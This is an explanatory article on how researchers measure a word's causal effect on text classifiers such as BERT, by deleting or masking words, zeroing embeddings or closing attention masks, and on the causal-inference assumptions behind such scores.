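# Masking words and dropping out embedding features to measure their causal effect on text classifiers

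## Text classifiers, word vectors and the idea of an intervention

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that label film reviews positive or negative, which is a form of sentiment classification. Many modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. A trained network contains millions of numbers, and no single one shows how much the word "boring" counts against a film. Researchers can measure this by removing the word from a review, running the classifier again and recording how much the prediction changes. They can also leave the text alone and switch off part of the network, such as a piece of the numerical code that represents the word. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind, made to see how it affects the output.

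The experiment is easy to run, but the result is harder to interpret, because what it means depends on how classifiers turn text into numbers and how they learned to do so.

### From a review to a probability

In *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the film review "entirely predictable and lacks energy" as an example. Their classifier is built on BERT, a Google language model described by Devlin, Chang and colleagues in *BERT* (2018). Prompting a large language model is now a more common way to label a review, according to Jurafsky and Martin. However, a BERT-based classifier is easier to experiment on because it outputs exactly one score per category.

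The program first splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary, which for BERT contains about 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. In an example from the *Glossary* in Hugging Face's software documentation, the tokenizer splits "VRAM" into "V", "RA" and "M". Removing a word therefore means removing all its tokens. The tokenizer also adds a classification token at the start of the text and a separator at the end, so the five words of the review become at least seven tokens.

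The model then looks up each token's row in a large table of numbers. That row is the token's word vector, or embedding. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, it has 768 numbers, one for each dimension. Training sets these numbers, and nobody assigns meanings to the dimensions. BERT adds two more vectors to every embedding, one for the token's position in the text and one for the segment it belongs to, since some tasks involve a pair of texts. A researcher who zeroes only the embedding of "lacks" therefore leaves in the information that something stands in that position.

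The vectors pass through a stack of hidden layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, and the individual numbers in these vectors are hidden units. The main operation is self-attention, which builds each new vector from a weighted mixture of information from all positions, both left and right. The embedding of "lacks" is the same in every text that contains the word, but after one layer its hidden vector also depends on "energy", and vice versa. By the later layers, information about a word has spread across the whole sequence, so switching off the word's vector halfway up the stack leaves some of that information at other positions, whereas removing the word before the first layer does not.

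The classifier multiplies the final vector of the classification token by a small table of weights to get one raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the review gets a score of −1 for positive and 2 for negative. The exponentials are about 0.37 and 7.39, so the probabilities are about 0.05 for positive and 0.95 for negative.

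Probabilities are an awkward scale for measuring changes, because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Log-odds avoid this. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and with two categories they equal the difference between the two logits, here −1 − 2 = −3. Adding 1 to log-odds of 0 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Adding 1 to log-odds of 4 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.993, although the evidence has grown by the same amount.

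In the simplest classifiers, a word's effect can be read from the model's weights without an experiment. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a film review using a model with six hand-made features. Each word from a list of positive words adds 2.5 to the log-odds that the review is positive, and each word from a list of negative words subtracts 5. The review has three positive words and two negative ones, and together with the remaining features they bring the total to 0.833, a probability of 0.70. Deleting the positive word "great" subtracts 2.5, plus about a hundredth because the length of the text is also a feature, and the probability drops to 0.16. Deleting either of the other positive words instead would have the same effect. BERT has no such weight for "great". The word's contribution depends on its neighbours and on how a dozen layers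 combine them, so people measure it by removing the word and observing how the output changes.

### Placeholders, masks and filling gaps

BERT's vocabulary contains several tokens that are not words, and experimenters often use them in place of a removed word. Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation defines three relevant ones. The unknown token (UNK) replaces any item that the vocabulary does not cover. The padding token (PAD) fills out short texts so that a computer can process texts of different lengths together. The mask token (MASK) marks a gap that the model has to fill.

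Padding tokens should not influence the result, so the model also receives an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros alongside the text. In an example from Hugging Face's glossary, a sentence of 8 tokens shares a batch with one of 19, so the software adds 11 padding tokens to the shorter sentence and gives it a mask of 8 ones followed by 11 zeros. Self-attention sets the score for each position marked zero to minus infinity before applying a softmax, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same method in models that read only from left to right, where it hides later words.

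The word "mask" therefore has two easily confused technical meanings. A mask token is an item in the text with its own vector, which every other position can use. A zero in the attention mask prevents the other positions from using the vector at that position. Both methods "mask out" a word, but they may change a prediction by different amounts.

The mask token comes from pre-training, the first of BERT's two training stages, in which the model learns from 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia by filling gaps. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random as targets. They replaced 80% of these targets with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the sentence is "lunch was delicious" and the target is "delicious". The model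 might receive "lunch was" followed by a mask token, "lunch was gasp", or the original sentence. In each case it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary and is trained to give "delicious" a high one. Such a model can also propose plausible replacements for a word that a researcher wants to remove.

The second stage is fine-tuning. Developers add the small table of classification weights and train on labelled texts, such as reviews with their ratings. These texts ordinarily contain no mask tokens, whereas about 12% of all tokens in pre-training are mask tokens (80% of 15%). Devlin and colleagues saw this mismatch as a drawback of their design and used the mixed replacement rule to reduce it. Ordinary fine-tuning still gives the sentiment classifier no practice at rating a review with a mask token in it.

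### Dropout in training and zeroing in an experiment

Dropout, a standard training technique, also sets numbers inside a network to zero. Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues proposed it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. Overfitting comes partly from hidden units that are useful only in combination with particular other units. Each time Hinton and his colleagues presented a training example, they omitted each hidden unit with a probability of one half, so that no unit could depend on another being present.

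Random omission weakens the signal that reaches the next layer, and something has to make up for this once training ends and all units are back. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, gave two remedies and showed how to make them equivalent. The original one shrinks the trained weights. The alternative enlarges the surviving units during training and leaves the finished network alone. Let $q$ be the chance of dropping a unit whose value is $h$. During training the unit takes the value 0 with probability $q$ and $h/(1-q)$ otherwise, so its average is

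$$q \cdot 0 + (1-q)\cdot\frac{h}{1-q} = h.$$

With $q$ at one half, a unit worth 3 becomes either 0 or 6. The widely used library PyTorch takes this second route, as its *Dropout* documentation describes, and its dropout function does nothing when the finished model makes predictions. In Srivastava's paper $p$ is the chance of keeping a unit, while in PyTorch it is the chance of zeroing one. BERT's default dropout rate in Hugging Face's library is only 0.1, which scales up the remaining units by about 11%.

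Dropout can act on word vectors too. In *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, a student report from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Zhang and Yang (2018) compared several ways of disturbing embeddings during training. One set single entries to zero at random, another replaced whole words with the unknown token, and a third set the same dimension to zero in every word of the sentence. They rescaled the remaining values when dropping entries or dimensions, but not when dropping words, because the sentence kept its length. The benefit was small across six datasets. Word dropout changed scores by −0.2 to +0.5 percentage points, and dimension dropout by 0 to +0.5.

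An intervention on a trained classifier may use the same line of code as dropout, but it serves a different purpose. The researcher chooses the target, such as the word "lacks" or a particular dimension or hidden unit, instead of selecting it at random. The weights stay fixed. Ordinary dropout is turned off because it would make two runs on the same review differ by chance, so the researcher could not attribute the change to the removal. Rescaling the remaining values would partly hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure, because it compensates for what was removed.

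Dropout in training might make a network steadier when a researcher later zeroes some of its values, but only to a limited extent. At BERT's default rate, dropout zeroes one in ten values, scattered at random. A researcher who zeroes a word sets all 768 entries of its vector to zero at once, and the chance of dropout doing this in training is negligible.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers change a classifier's input, rather than only checking which words accompany positive predictions, because a word can accompany those predictions without influencing them. Suppose reviewers who enjoyed a film mention its soundtrack more often than reviewers who did not, and a classifier gives "soundtrack" no weight. Reviews with the word still receive higher scores on average, because they also tend to contain "loved" and "gorgeous", and the classifier responds to those. Deleting "soundtrack" from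 every review would not change any of the predictions.

A word can also affect a classifier's predictions without being correlated with them. The word "not" might be equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so show no correlation with the predictions, but deleting it from "not bad" could turn a favourable score into an unfavourable one.

Statisticians and computer scientists have a vocabulary for this difference. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the example of an online forum where users who display a female icon get fewer likes. The question is whether the icon is the reason. The icon is the treatment, whose effect is in question, and the number of likes is the outcome. A counterfactual is what would have happened under the other treatment, here the number of likes the same post would have received with a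 male icon. If $Y(1)$ is the outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it, the individual effect for one post is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The average effect is the mean of that difference over all posts, though the mean can also be taken over a subgroup, such as posts about politics.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If experienced users are the ones who change their icon, and they also write more popular posts, comparing likes mixes the effect of the icon with the effect of experience. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a treatment from intervening to apply it. $P(Y \mid T=1)$ describes the outcome $Y$ among cases where the treatment $T$ happens to be present, and $P(Y \mid do(T=1))$ describes the outcome when someone intervenes to make the treatment present. In the soundtrack example,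 the word's presence predicts a higher score, but adding the word to a text doesn't change the score.

The forum can't measure an icon's effect on an individual post, because each post goes out with one icon and nobody observes both outcomes. It would have to assign icons at random and estimate the average effect instead. But anyone with access to a trained classifier can measure the word's effect on the individual review by running the classifier with and without the word and comparing the two outputs.

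Such a comparison reveals a fact about the classifier, which is not always a fact about the world. Feder and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a diagnosis from patient records. Its training records come from several hospitals that differ in how often they see the disease and how they write up cases, so the system learns to give weight to formatting marks. Changing the formatting can then change the predicted diagnosis, even though formatting doesn't cause illness. Intervening on the text reveals nothing about the disease, but it can expose this dependence, which is useful to know before the system is used at a new hospital.

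Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed a general method for examining language networks by removing input words, dimensions of word vectors or hidden units. The method erases an item, runs the trained network again, and compares the log-probability of the correct label before and after. They called the relative change the item's importance. An earlier approach, which Li had also worked on, estimated an input's influence from the slope of the output with respect to that input. Li and colleagues objected that this approach makes too strong an assumption by treating the decision score as a linear combination of the inputs. Erasure doesn't need this assumption because it measures the output after the change instead of extrapolating to it.

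Li and colleagues applied the method to dimensions in small tagging networks, and used it to rank sentiment words and to search for the fewest words whose removal flips a decision. A score could be negative, meaning that the network did better without the item, and they used such cases to find the network's mistakes. Their sentiment classifiers were recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. BERT and its mask token appeared two years later.

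## What the causal effect of a word on a prediction means

Researchers who mask a word or switch off part of its vector usually take the resulting change in the output as the word's causal effect. *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) describes token masking and embedding dropout this way. The definition does not specify what replaces the word, which number counts as the output, or which texts are included in the average. Researchers who choose differently on these points can report different effects for the same word in the same classifier.

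### The definition

Let $x$ be a text, $i$ one of its words and $f(x)$ the classifier's output, for instance the probability of "positive". A removal operator is the rule that says what replaces the word: nothing, a mask token, another word and so on. Under a given operator, the word effect is

$$\Delta_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(\text{word } i \text{ removed from } x)\big].$$

The expectation matters only when the operator has a random element, such as drawing a replacement word by chance. Otherwise there is a single altered text, and the effect is the original prediction minus the prediction for that text. If a classifier gives "The movie was great" a probability of 0.97, and 0.60 once a mask token replaces "great", the effect of "great" is 0.37. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) makes the same point about changing a concept in a text, such as a job applicant's race.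 When the process that writes the altered text is deterministic, the difference between the two predictions is the effect itself, not an estimate of it. *LIBERTy* subtracts the original output from the altered one, so its signs are the reverse of those used here.

We need very little causal knowledge to call this difference causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the inputs of an algorithm as the causes of its output. They distinguish the features of a real object from the values the program receives. These are normally the same, but an experimenter can make them differ by removing a word the reviewer wrote, such as "soundtrack", before the program receives the review. The experimenter only needs to know that the program computes its output from its input, not why reviewers mention soundtracks.

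To describe a word's effect in general, one averages over the set $D_w$ of texts that contain the word $w$:

$$\bar{\Delta}(w) = \frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{x \in D_w} \Delta_w(x).$$

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar average for features that are either present or absent, but takes it over all cases, including those without the feature. For a word, this requires inserting it into texts that lack it and choosing where to put it. Frees and Pollack put it at the front of the review and acknowledge that this produces texts nobody would write. Averaging only over texts that contain the word avoids this problem. Either average can hide large effects of opposite sign. If "not" raises the score of "not bad" by 0.4 and lowers the score of "not good" by 0.4, its average effect over the two is zero.

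An experimenter could also compare a word with another word instead of with its absence. *MindCraft* (2025) gives the example of replacing "great" with "terrible" in "The movie was great". *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant only if changing it from any possible value to any other leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. A word can have a removal effect of zero and still fail this stricter test. For example, deleting "great" from a glowing review might leave the score where it was, while replacing it with "terrible" lowers the score sharply.

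### Three choices behind every score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 methods for explaining models and found that each one combines three independent choices: how to remove features, which behavior of the model to measure, and how to summarize the results.

Covert and colleagues require that the output not depend on a feature's value once the feature is removed. Blurring part of an image fails this requirement because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible. A mask token meets the requirement if it is the same whatever word it replaces. But a rare word such as "VRAM" can consist of three tokens, and replacing each with a mask token still reveals that the missing word was long or unusual.

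Some operators average over many replacements, and researchers disagree about which replacements to use. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that always agree and a function that uses only one of them. In a version with reviews, half the reviews contain both "loved" and "soundtrack", and the other half contain neither. The classifier outputs 1 if "loved" is present and 0 otherwise. To remove "loved" from a review that has both words, one could draw replacements from the reviews that contain "soundtrack". All of these contain "loved", so the average output is still 1 and the effect of "loved" is zero, even though it is the only word the classifier uses. One could instead include "loved" half the time, which is its rate across all reviews, regardless of "soundtrack". The average output then falls to 0.5, so the effect is 0.5.

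Janzing and colleagues argue for the overall rate. They worked with Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and showed that the context-dependent average gives credit even to the unused feature. Covert and colleagues argue that only the context-dependent average is consistent with the axioms of probability. The context-dependent average measures what a word adds to the information in the other words, while the overall rate measures how the classifier responds when the word changes and the other words stay the same. The overall rate is closer to what people mean by a word's effect on a classifier, but computing it requires the classifier to score reviews with "soundtrack" and without "loved", and no such review exists in this example.

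The **behavior** measured can be a probability, its log-odds, the predicted label, or the model's error against the true label, as in Li and colleagues' erasure score. The same words can rank differently depending on which of these is measured. The table shows three invented reviews, each with and without one word.

| Review | Log-odds with the word | Log-odds without it | Change in log-odds | Change in probability | Label flips |
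|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.46 | yes |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | no |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | yes |

On the log-odds scale, the words in A and B have equally strong effects and the word in C has a weak one. On the probability scale, C's word has more than twice the effect of B's. If only label flips count, C's word has an effect and B's does not. Within a single review and with two categories, the signed effects of words have the same order on the log-odds and probability scales, but the sizes of those effects may not. For example, in a review with log-odds of 3, removing a word of praise might lower the log-odds to 1, and removing a complaint might raise them to 6. The complaint then has the larger effect in log-odds (3 against 2) but the smaller one in probability (0.04 against 0.22).

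The scale also matters when an operator averages over several replacements. If two of them give log-odds of 0 and 4, the average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.74. Log-odds seem better for comparing how much evidence a word provides in different texts, and label flips seem better for someone who cares only about the decision. A score is hard to use for either purpose if its scale isn't reported.

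**Summary.** Write $u(S)$ for the measured behavior when only the words in the set $S$ are available, and $D$ for all the words of the text. The leave-one-out score of word $i$ is

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

One can also measure $u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$, the effect of adding the word to an empty text. The Shapley value averages the word's effect over all subsets of the other words. A review of 20 words needs 20 removals for its leave-one-out scores, whereas an exact Shapley calculation involves all $2^{20}$ subsets, more than a million. Covert and colleagues point out that leave-one-out scores neglect interactions between features.

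### Three questions about one word

A statement such as "the word *love* makes reviews positive" can mean three things. It can mean that adding or removing "love" changes a classifier's output. It can mean that the word changes how a human reader judges the review, or changes the review's correct label. Or it can mean only that reviews containing "love" are more often positive. These quantities can differ in size and even in sign.

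It is easy to confuse a classifier's behavior with a correlation in its data. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes training images in which the presence of cars has a correlation of 0.8 with that of bicycles. Many explanation methods then wrongly give cars as a reason for classifying an image as a bicycle.

A change to a text can also affect a classifier and a human reader differently, and some datasets let researchers measure both effects. In *CEBaB* (2022), a collection of restaurant reviews, people rewrote reviews to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food. Researchers can compare human ratings of the two versions to measure the effect on readers, then compare a classifier's predictions for the same versions to measure the effect on the classifier. A classifier that had learned to read as people do would show similar effects, so a large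 gap suggests that it reads the reviews differently.

An effect on a model need not point to a cause in the world, as with the formatting marks that changed a predicted diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues worked out when it does. They prove that a feature's average effect on the model is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- the data have no relevant unobserved variables;
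- the independencies in the data match the causal structure;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly;
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome.

The last condition is doubtful for many text datasets. When annotators read a text and label it, the words cause the label. When film reviewers choose the label themselves by giving stars, their opinion comes first and shapes the words.

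In CausalSent, Frees and Pollack studied the effect of the word "love" in 50,000 film reviews from IMDB. Reviews containing "love" were 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive. After adjusting for the rest of the text, they estimated that the word itself raises the probability of a positive label by only 2.9 points, with individual runs between 2.3 and 3.4. They found the small effect plausible after looking at a sample of reviews, where "love" often had nothing to do with the reviewer's verdict, as when a character falls in love or the reviewer mentions *Love Actually*.

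Their estimator has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big[g(x_j,1) - g(x_j,0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\alpha(x_j)\big[y_j - g(x_j)\big].$$

Here $g(x_j,1)$ is a network's prediction for review $j$ with "love" in it, and $g(x_j,0)$ is its prediction with the word masked. The first sum is therefore an average word effect on $g$, as defined above. The second sum compares the network's predictions with the actual labels $y_j$ and corrects for its errors, using weights $\alpha$ that a second part of the network learns. The first sum is enough to measure how $g$ responds to "love", but Frees and Pollack add the correction because they want to know the word's effect on the labels.

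There are reasons to be cautious about the 2.9-point estimate. To test the method, Frees and Pollack planted a word such as "artichoke" in randomly chosen reviews and flipped labels to create an effect of known size. The average error was 20 to 28% of the planted effect with the best-performing output layer and the training procedure they later used on the real reviews. Because they planted the word at random, comparing the labels of reviews with and without it would also have recovered the effect, so the test doesn't show that the method can remove confounding. An estimate restricted to reviews that contain "love" was −0.66 points, and Frees and Pollack say they do not trust it. It is also unclear what even an accurate estimate would mean, since IMDB labels come from the writers' own star ratings and deleting "love" from a published review would not change its label.

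### What observational estimates have to assume

Estimating a word's effect from existing texts requires comparable texts with and without the word. One requirement is no hidden confounding, which Feder and colleagues call conditional ignorability. Among reviews that are alike in everything the researcher adjusts for, the presence of "love" must be unrelated to how positive they would be with or without it. Another requirement is overlap, or positivity, which means that every kind of review must have some chance of containing the word and some chance of lacking it. If every review of a romance contains "love", there are no romance reviews without the word to compare them with.

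Lack of overlap makes the estimated effect unreliable. A standard method weights each review containing the word by $1/e$, where $e$ is the probability that a review like it contains the word. If $e = 0.01$, the review counts a hundred times, so a few unusual reviews can determine the result. Frees and Pollack avoided this division by having their network learn the weights another way, but they name the violation of overlap as the main limitation of their work.

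An experimenter who sets the classifier's input needs neither assumption in that form. Both conditions use the same review with its other words unchanged, so nothing confounds the comparison. If no romance without "love" exists, the experimenter can make one by deleting the word. Some difficulty remains, because the classifier may never have been trained on a text like the edited one.

Feder and colleagues list another assumption, consistency, which random assignment does not guarantee. It fails when a treatment comes in several versions with different effects, such as a forum icon that is sometimes red and sometimes blue. A word can also be removed in different ways, and deleting it can lead to a different output than masking it. The word's effect therefore has no definite value until the experimenter specifies how it is removed.

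The observational problem is hard to avoid with human readers. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) distinguish two effects that a property of a text can have on readers. The natural effect is defined by comparing texts as they occur, so the natural effect of humor in film scripts includes the effect of the optimism that tends to come with it. The isolated effect is defined by comparing texts with and without humor when the rest of the language has the same distribution in both groups. Randomly assigning readers to texts removes confounding from outside the text, but humorous scripts remain more optimistic. A word's effect on a classifier is isolated by construction if the edit changes nothing else in the text.

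To estimate an isolated effect on readers, Lin and colleagues have to represent "the rest of the language" with a limited set of numbers. A rich representation predicts readers' responses well, but it may almost determine whether the property is present, which leaves little overlap. A sparse representation preserves overlap but omits things that matter. They call this the fidelity-overlap tradeoff and derive a bound on the resulting bias that grows with both kinds of error.

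In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) analyze the extreme case, in which the representation encodes the treatment itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether positive wording in product reviews leads readers to buy. Books and films differ both in how often people buy them and in how positive their reviews are, so the researcher tries to adjust for product type using a language model's representation of the whole review. That representation also contains the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" or "hated". Positive and negative reviews therefore end up in separate regions, and no review has a counterpart in the other group.

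They put a limit on how much overlap can survive. Let $e_b$ be the probability of treatment given the representation, and let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting treatment from it. For any margin $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5,

$$\Pr(\alpha \le e_b \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R_b}{\alpha}.$$

Every text inside the margin contributes an error of at least $\alpha$, so few texts can lie there if the total error is small. For example, if a classifier could recognize the treatment with 1% error, at most 10% of the texts would have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

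To address this, Neubrander and colleagues hide the treatment words before learning the representation. In simulations with topic models, which describe a text by the mixture of subjects in it, an average of 99.98% of documents had treatment probabilities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting the treatment words cut this to 1.7% and reduced the bias of one common estimator from 0.09 to below 0.01, for a true effect of 0.5. In tests with real Amazon reviews, simulated outcomes and a small model related to BERT, 87 to 98% of reviews fell within that range with masking, compared with 2 to 6% for an existing method that leaves the words visible. Some bias remained with masking, and in the harder of two tests with yes-or-no outcomes it was 0.10, compared with 0.23 without any adjustment.

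Masking serves a different purpose here than in a word-effect experiment. Neubrander and colleagues mask words to keep the treatment out of the adjustment variables, and they estimate the effect by switching a separate treatment variable on and off, not by measuring the change that the mask produces. They return to the unmasked text to compute the final estimate, because the pattern of mask tokens can itself reveal which group a text belongs to. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a statistical procedure that subtracts the treatment information from the finished embeddings.

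Embeddings can also serve as the treatment. In *Text Embedding as Treatment*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that representing a word as simply present or absent works poorly for rare words and not at all for new ones. They group contexts by similarity and train networks to estimate a word's effect on sentiment from its embedding, so they can estimate effects for words that were not in the training data. They then use these estimates to weight words when training a sentiment classifier. This method again estimates how words affect sentiment, and it does not zero the embeddings of a trained classifier.

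### From a changed output to a word the model relied on

If a classifier's output falls from 0.97 to 0.60 after an edit, the edit caused the fall. That much needs no further assumption. But people usually draw a stronger conclusion, namely that the classifier relied on the word when it scored the original text. That step depends on several premises:

1. The edit removes only the word.
2. The response to the edited text reflects what the model learned about texts.
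3. The effect with all other words in place is the word's contribution.
4. When the target is a latent feature (a hidden unit or direction taken to carry some property of the text), the part set to zero carries that feature and nothing else.

Premise 1 is needed because if an edit changes two things, we cannot tell which of them changed the output. Deleting "lacks" from "entirely predictable and lacks energy" leaves "entirely predictable and energy", which is ungrammatical and has "energy" one position earlier. Replacing "lacks" with a mask token keeps "energy" in its position but adds a token that was not in the original text. Any of these side effects could account for part of the change in the output.

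Premise 2 is about the classifier's output on the edited text. A network produces an output for any sequence of tokens, including sequences unlike anything in its training data. For example, a classifier might lower the positive score by 0.1 whenever a sentence is ungrammatical. Any word whose removal breaks the grammar, even "the", would then have a measured effect of 0.1. This effect would be real and repeatable, but it wouldn't show how the classifier treats "the" in an intact review.

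Even if the edit is perfect and the classifier responds sensibly, we still need premise 3, which concerns what a leave-one-out score measures. The score shows whether a word was necessary given the others, which differs from whether it would have been sufficient alone. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and a review contains both. Removing either word changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, although the prediction depends entirely on them. Suppose another classifier outputs 1 for "not bad" only when both words are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

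Premise 4 applies to experiments inside the network. If one dimension of the word vectors helps to encode both sentiment and formality, setting it to zero disturbs both, and the change in the output can't be attributed to either alone. A feature may also be spread over many dimensions, in which case zeroing one leaves most of the feature in place and makes it look unimportant. Feldman and colleagues strengthened single features inside language models to produce texts that differ in one respect. They write that such steering is rarely "surgical" and tends to alter related features too, so they adjust for those changes afterwards. Zeroing a hidden unit also relies on premise 2, because the later layers may then receive a combination of values that never arose in training.

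## Ways to remove a word from the input

To measure a word's effect, the experimenter compares a text with a second version that lacks the word. The comparison isolates that word only if the two versions differ in nothing else, and none of the usual removal operators fully achieves this. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five operators in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that the replacement determines which altered input is compared with the original, so each operator measures a different effect. The table shows what happens to "lacks" in "entirely predictable and lacks energy". BERT gives the classification token position 0, so "energy" is in position 5 of the original review.

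| Operator | What the classifier receives | Position of "energy" | Question: what would the output be if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "entirely predictable and energy" | 4 | the text were one word shorter? |
| Zero vector | five positions, with zeros as the word vector of the fourth | 5 | this position had no word vector? |
| Placeholder token | a special token between "and" and "energy" | 5 | an unreadable word or a gap stood here? |
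| Closed attention mask | all five words, but the other positions cannot use "lacks" | 5 | the other positions had no access to this word? |
| Substitution | several reviews, such as "entirely predictable and needs energy" | 5 | the writer had chosen another word that fits? |

### Deletion

Deletion takes all of a word's tokens out of the sequence. The result is ordinary text with no placeholder, so the method works even when researchers can only send text to the model. But every later word moves up, and BERT adds a different position vector to it than before. For example, deleting "lacks" moves "energy" from position 5 to position 4, so the measured effect of "lacks" includes the effect of that move.

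Deleting some words also damages a sentence's grammar more than deleting others. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) discusses a review that calls a director "a very original artist". Deleting "very" leaves "a original artist", which has the wrong article, while deleting "original" leaves "a very artist", which makes no sense. If a classifier responds to bad grammar, that response affects the two words' scores by different amounts.

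Pham and colleagues call the deletion score a biased estimate of the word's causal effect because it relies on a single unrealistic text. They are right under their definition of the treatment, which is keeping the word or "realistically" removing it. But the deletion score exactly measures how the output changes when the word is cut, because the classifier gives one definite output for the shorter text.

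### Zero vectors and placeholder tokens

Zeroing the word vector preserves the length of the text and the position of every other word. BERT still adds the position and segment vectors to the zeros, then rescales the sum to a standard size (layer normalization). The first layer therefore receives a full-sized vector that contains only position and segment information, which no ordinary word would produce.

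Even a vector that is exactly zero affects self-attention. In a simplified layer without position vectors or constant terms, a zeroed word has an attention score of 0, which the softmax exponentiates to $e^0 = 1$. If two other words have scores of 2 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the zeroed word receives 1/11.11, or 9%, of the attention. It adds nothing to the layer's weighted sum, so the output is 9% smaller than if the other two words shared all the attention.

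A removed word can be replaced with a placeholder token, which has its own vector, so the choice of token matters. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the padding token and calls it "zero" because it is item 0 in BERT's vocabulary. An experiment described as zero erasure may therefore use either a vector of zeros or a padding token, which are different inputs. In one example from the paper, a classifier gives the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890. The comma is unlikely to be such strong evidence of a positive review, and Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to the unfamiliar input.

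BERT splits most rare words into known pieces, so the unknown token seldom occurs in ordinary English text. Kim and colleagues rejected the mask token because it never appears in ordinary fine-tuning.

BERT was also pre-trained to predict the word behind a mask token, and a classifier built on BERT may keep some of that ability. If a mask token replaces "balloons" in "hot air balloons", the hidden vector at that position may resemble the one for "balloons". The measured effect of removing the word would then be small because the network has partly restored it. Hase and colleagues found that classifiers stay more accurate when words are replaced with mask tokens than when they are deleted, which is consistent with the network restoring masked words but doesn't prove it.

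### Closing the attention mask

Hase and colleagues also introduced an operator that leaves the word in the sequence but sets its entry in the attention mask to zero. This prevents every other position from attending to the word in any layer, without adding a foreign symbol to the text. It still leaves a gap in the position numbers. If the fourth word is removed, for example, the classifier receives information from positions 3 and 5 but not 4. BERT's attention mask normally has zeros only for the padding at the end of a text, so a zero in the middle is unusual.

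Unlike a zeroed word, a closed word receives no attention. In the example above, closing the word instead of zeroing it would raise the other two words' shares of attention from 67% and 24% to 73% and 27%. Their contributions grow because the softmax weights always sum to 100%. Any method that takes a word out of the mixture has this side effect, including deletion.

The network still computes vectors at the closed position. These do not affect the prediction if the classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token. Some classifiers instead average the final vectors of all positions (mean pooling). For these, the experimenter must also exclude the closed position from the average.

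In language models that write text from left to right, researchers sometimes block attention to part of the text from only one later token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how steps in a model's written reasoning affect what it writes next. It approximates removing a step by setting the attention from a chosen target token to that step to zero. This blocks the direct route from the step to the target, but tokens between them may already contain information from the step, which the target can still access. Blocking attention to the step from every later token would close this indirect route too.

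*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token's influence on the text a model generates by how much removing the token would change that text. Accurate removal methods often require a lot of computation, so the paper considers attention weights, which take less computation to read, as a substitute. It cites earlier work in which attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. A large attention weight shows that one position takes much of its information from another, but the output may not depend on that information.

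### Soft masks

A soft mask multiplies a word vector by a number between 0 and 1 instead of setting the vector to zero. Multiplying the vector (0.8, −0.4) by 0.25 gives (0.2, −0.1), which is a quarter as long and points in the same direction.

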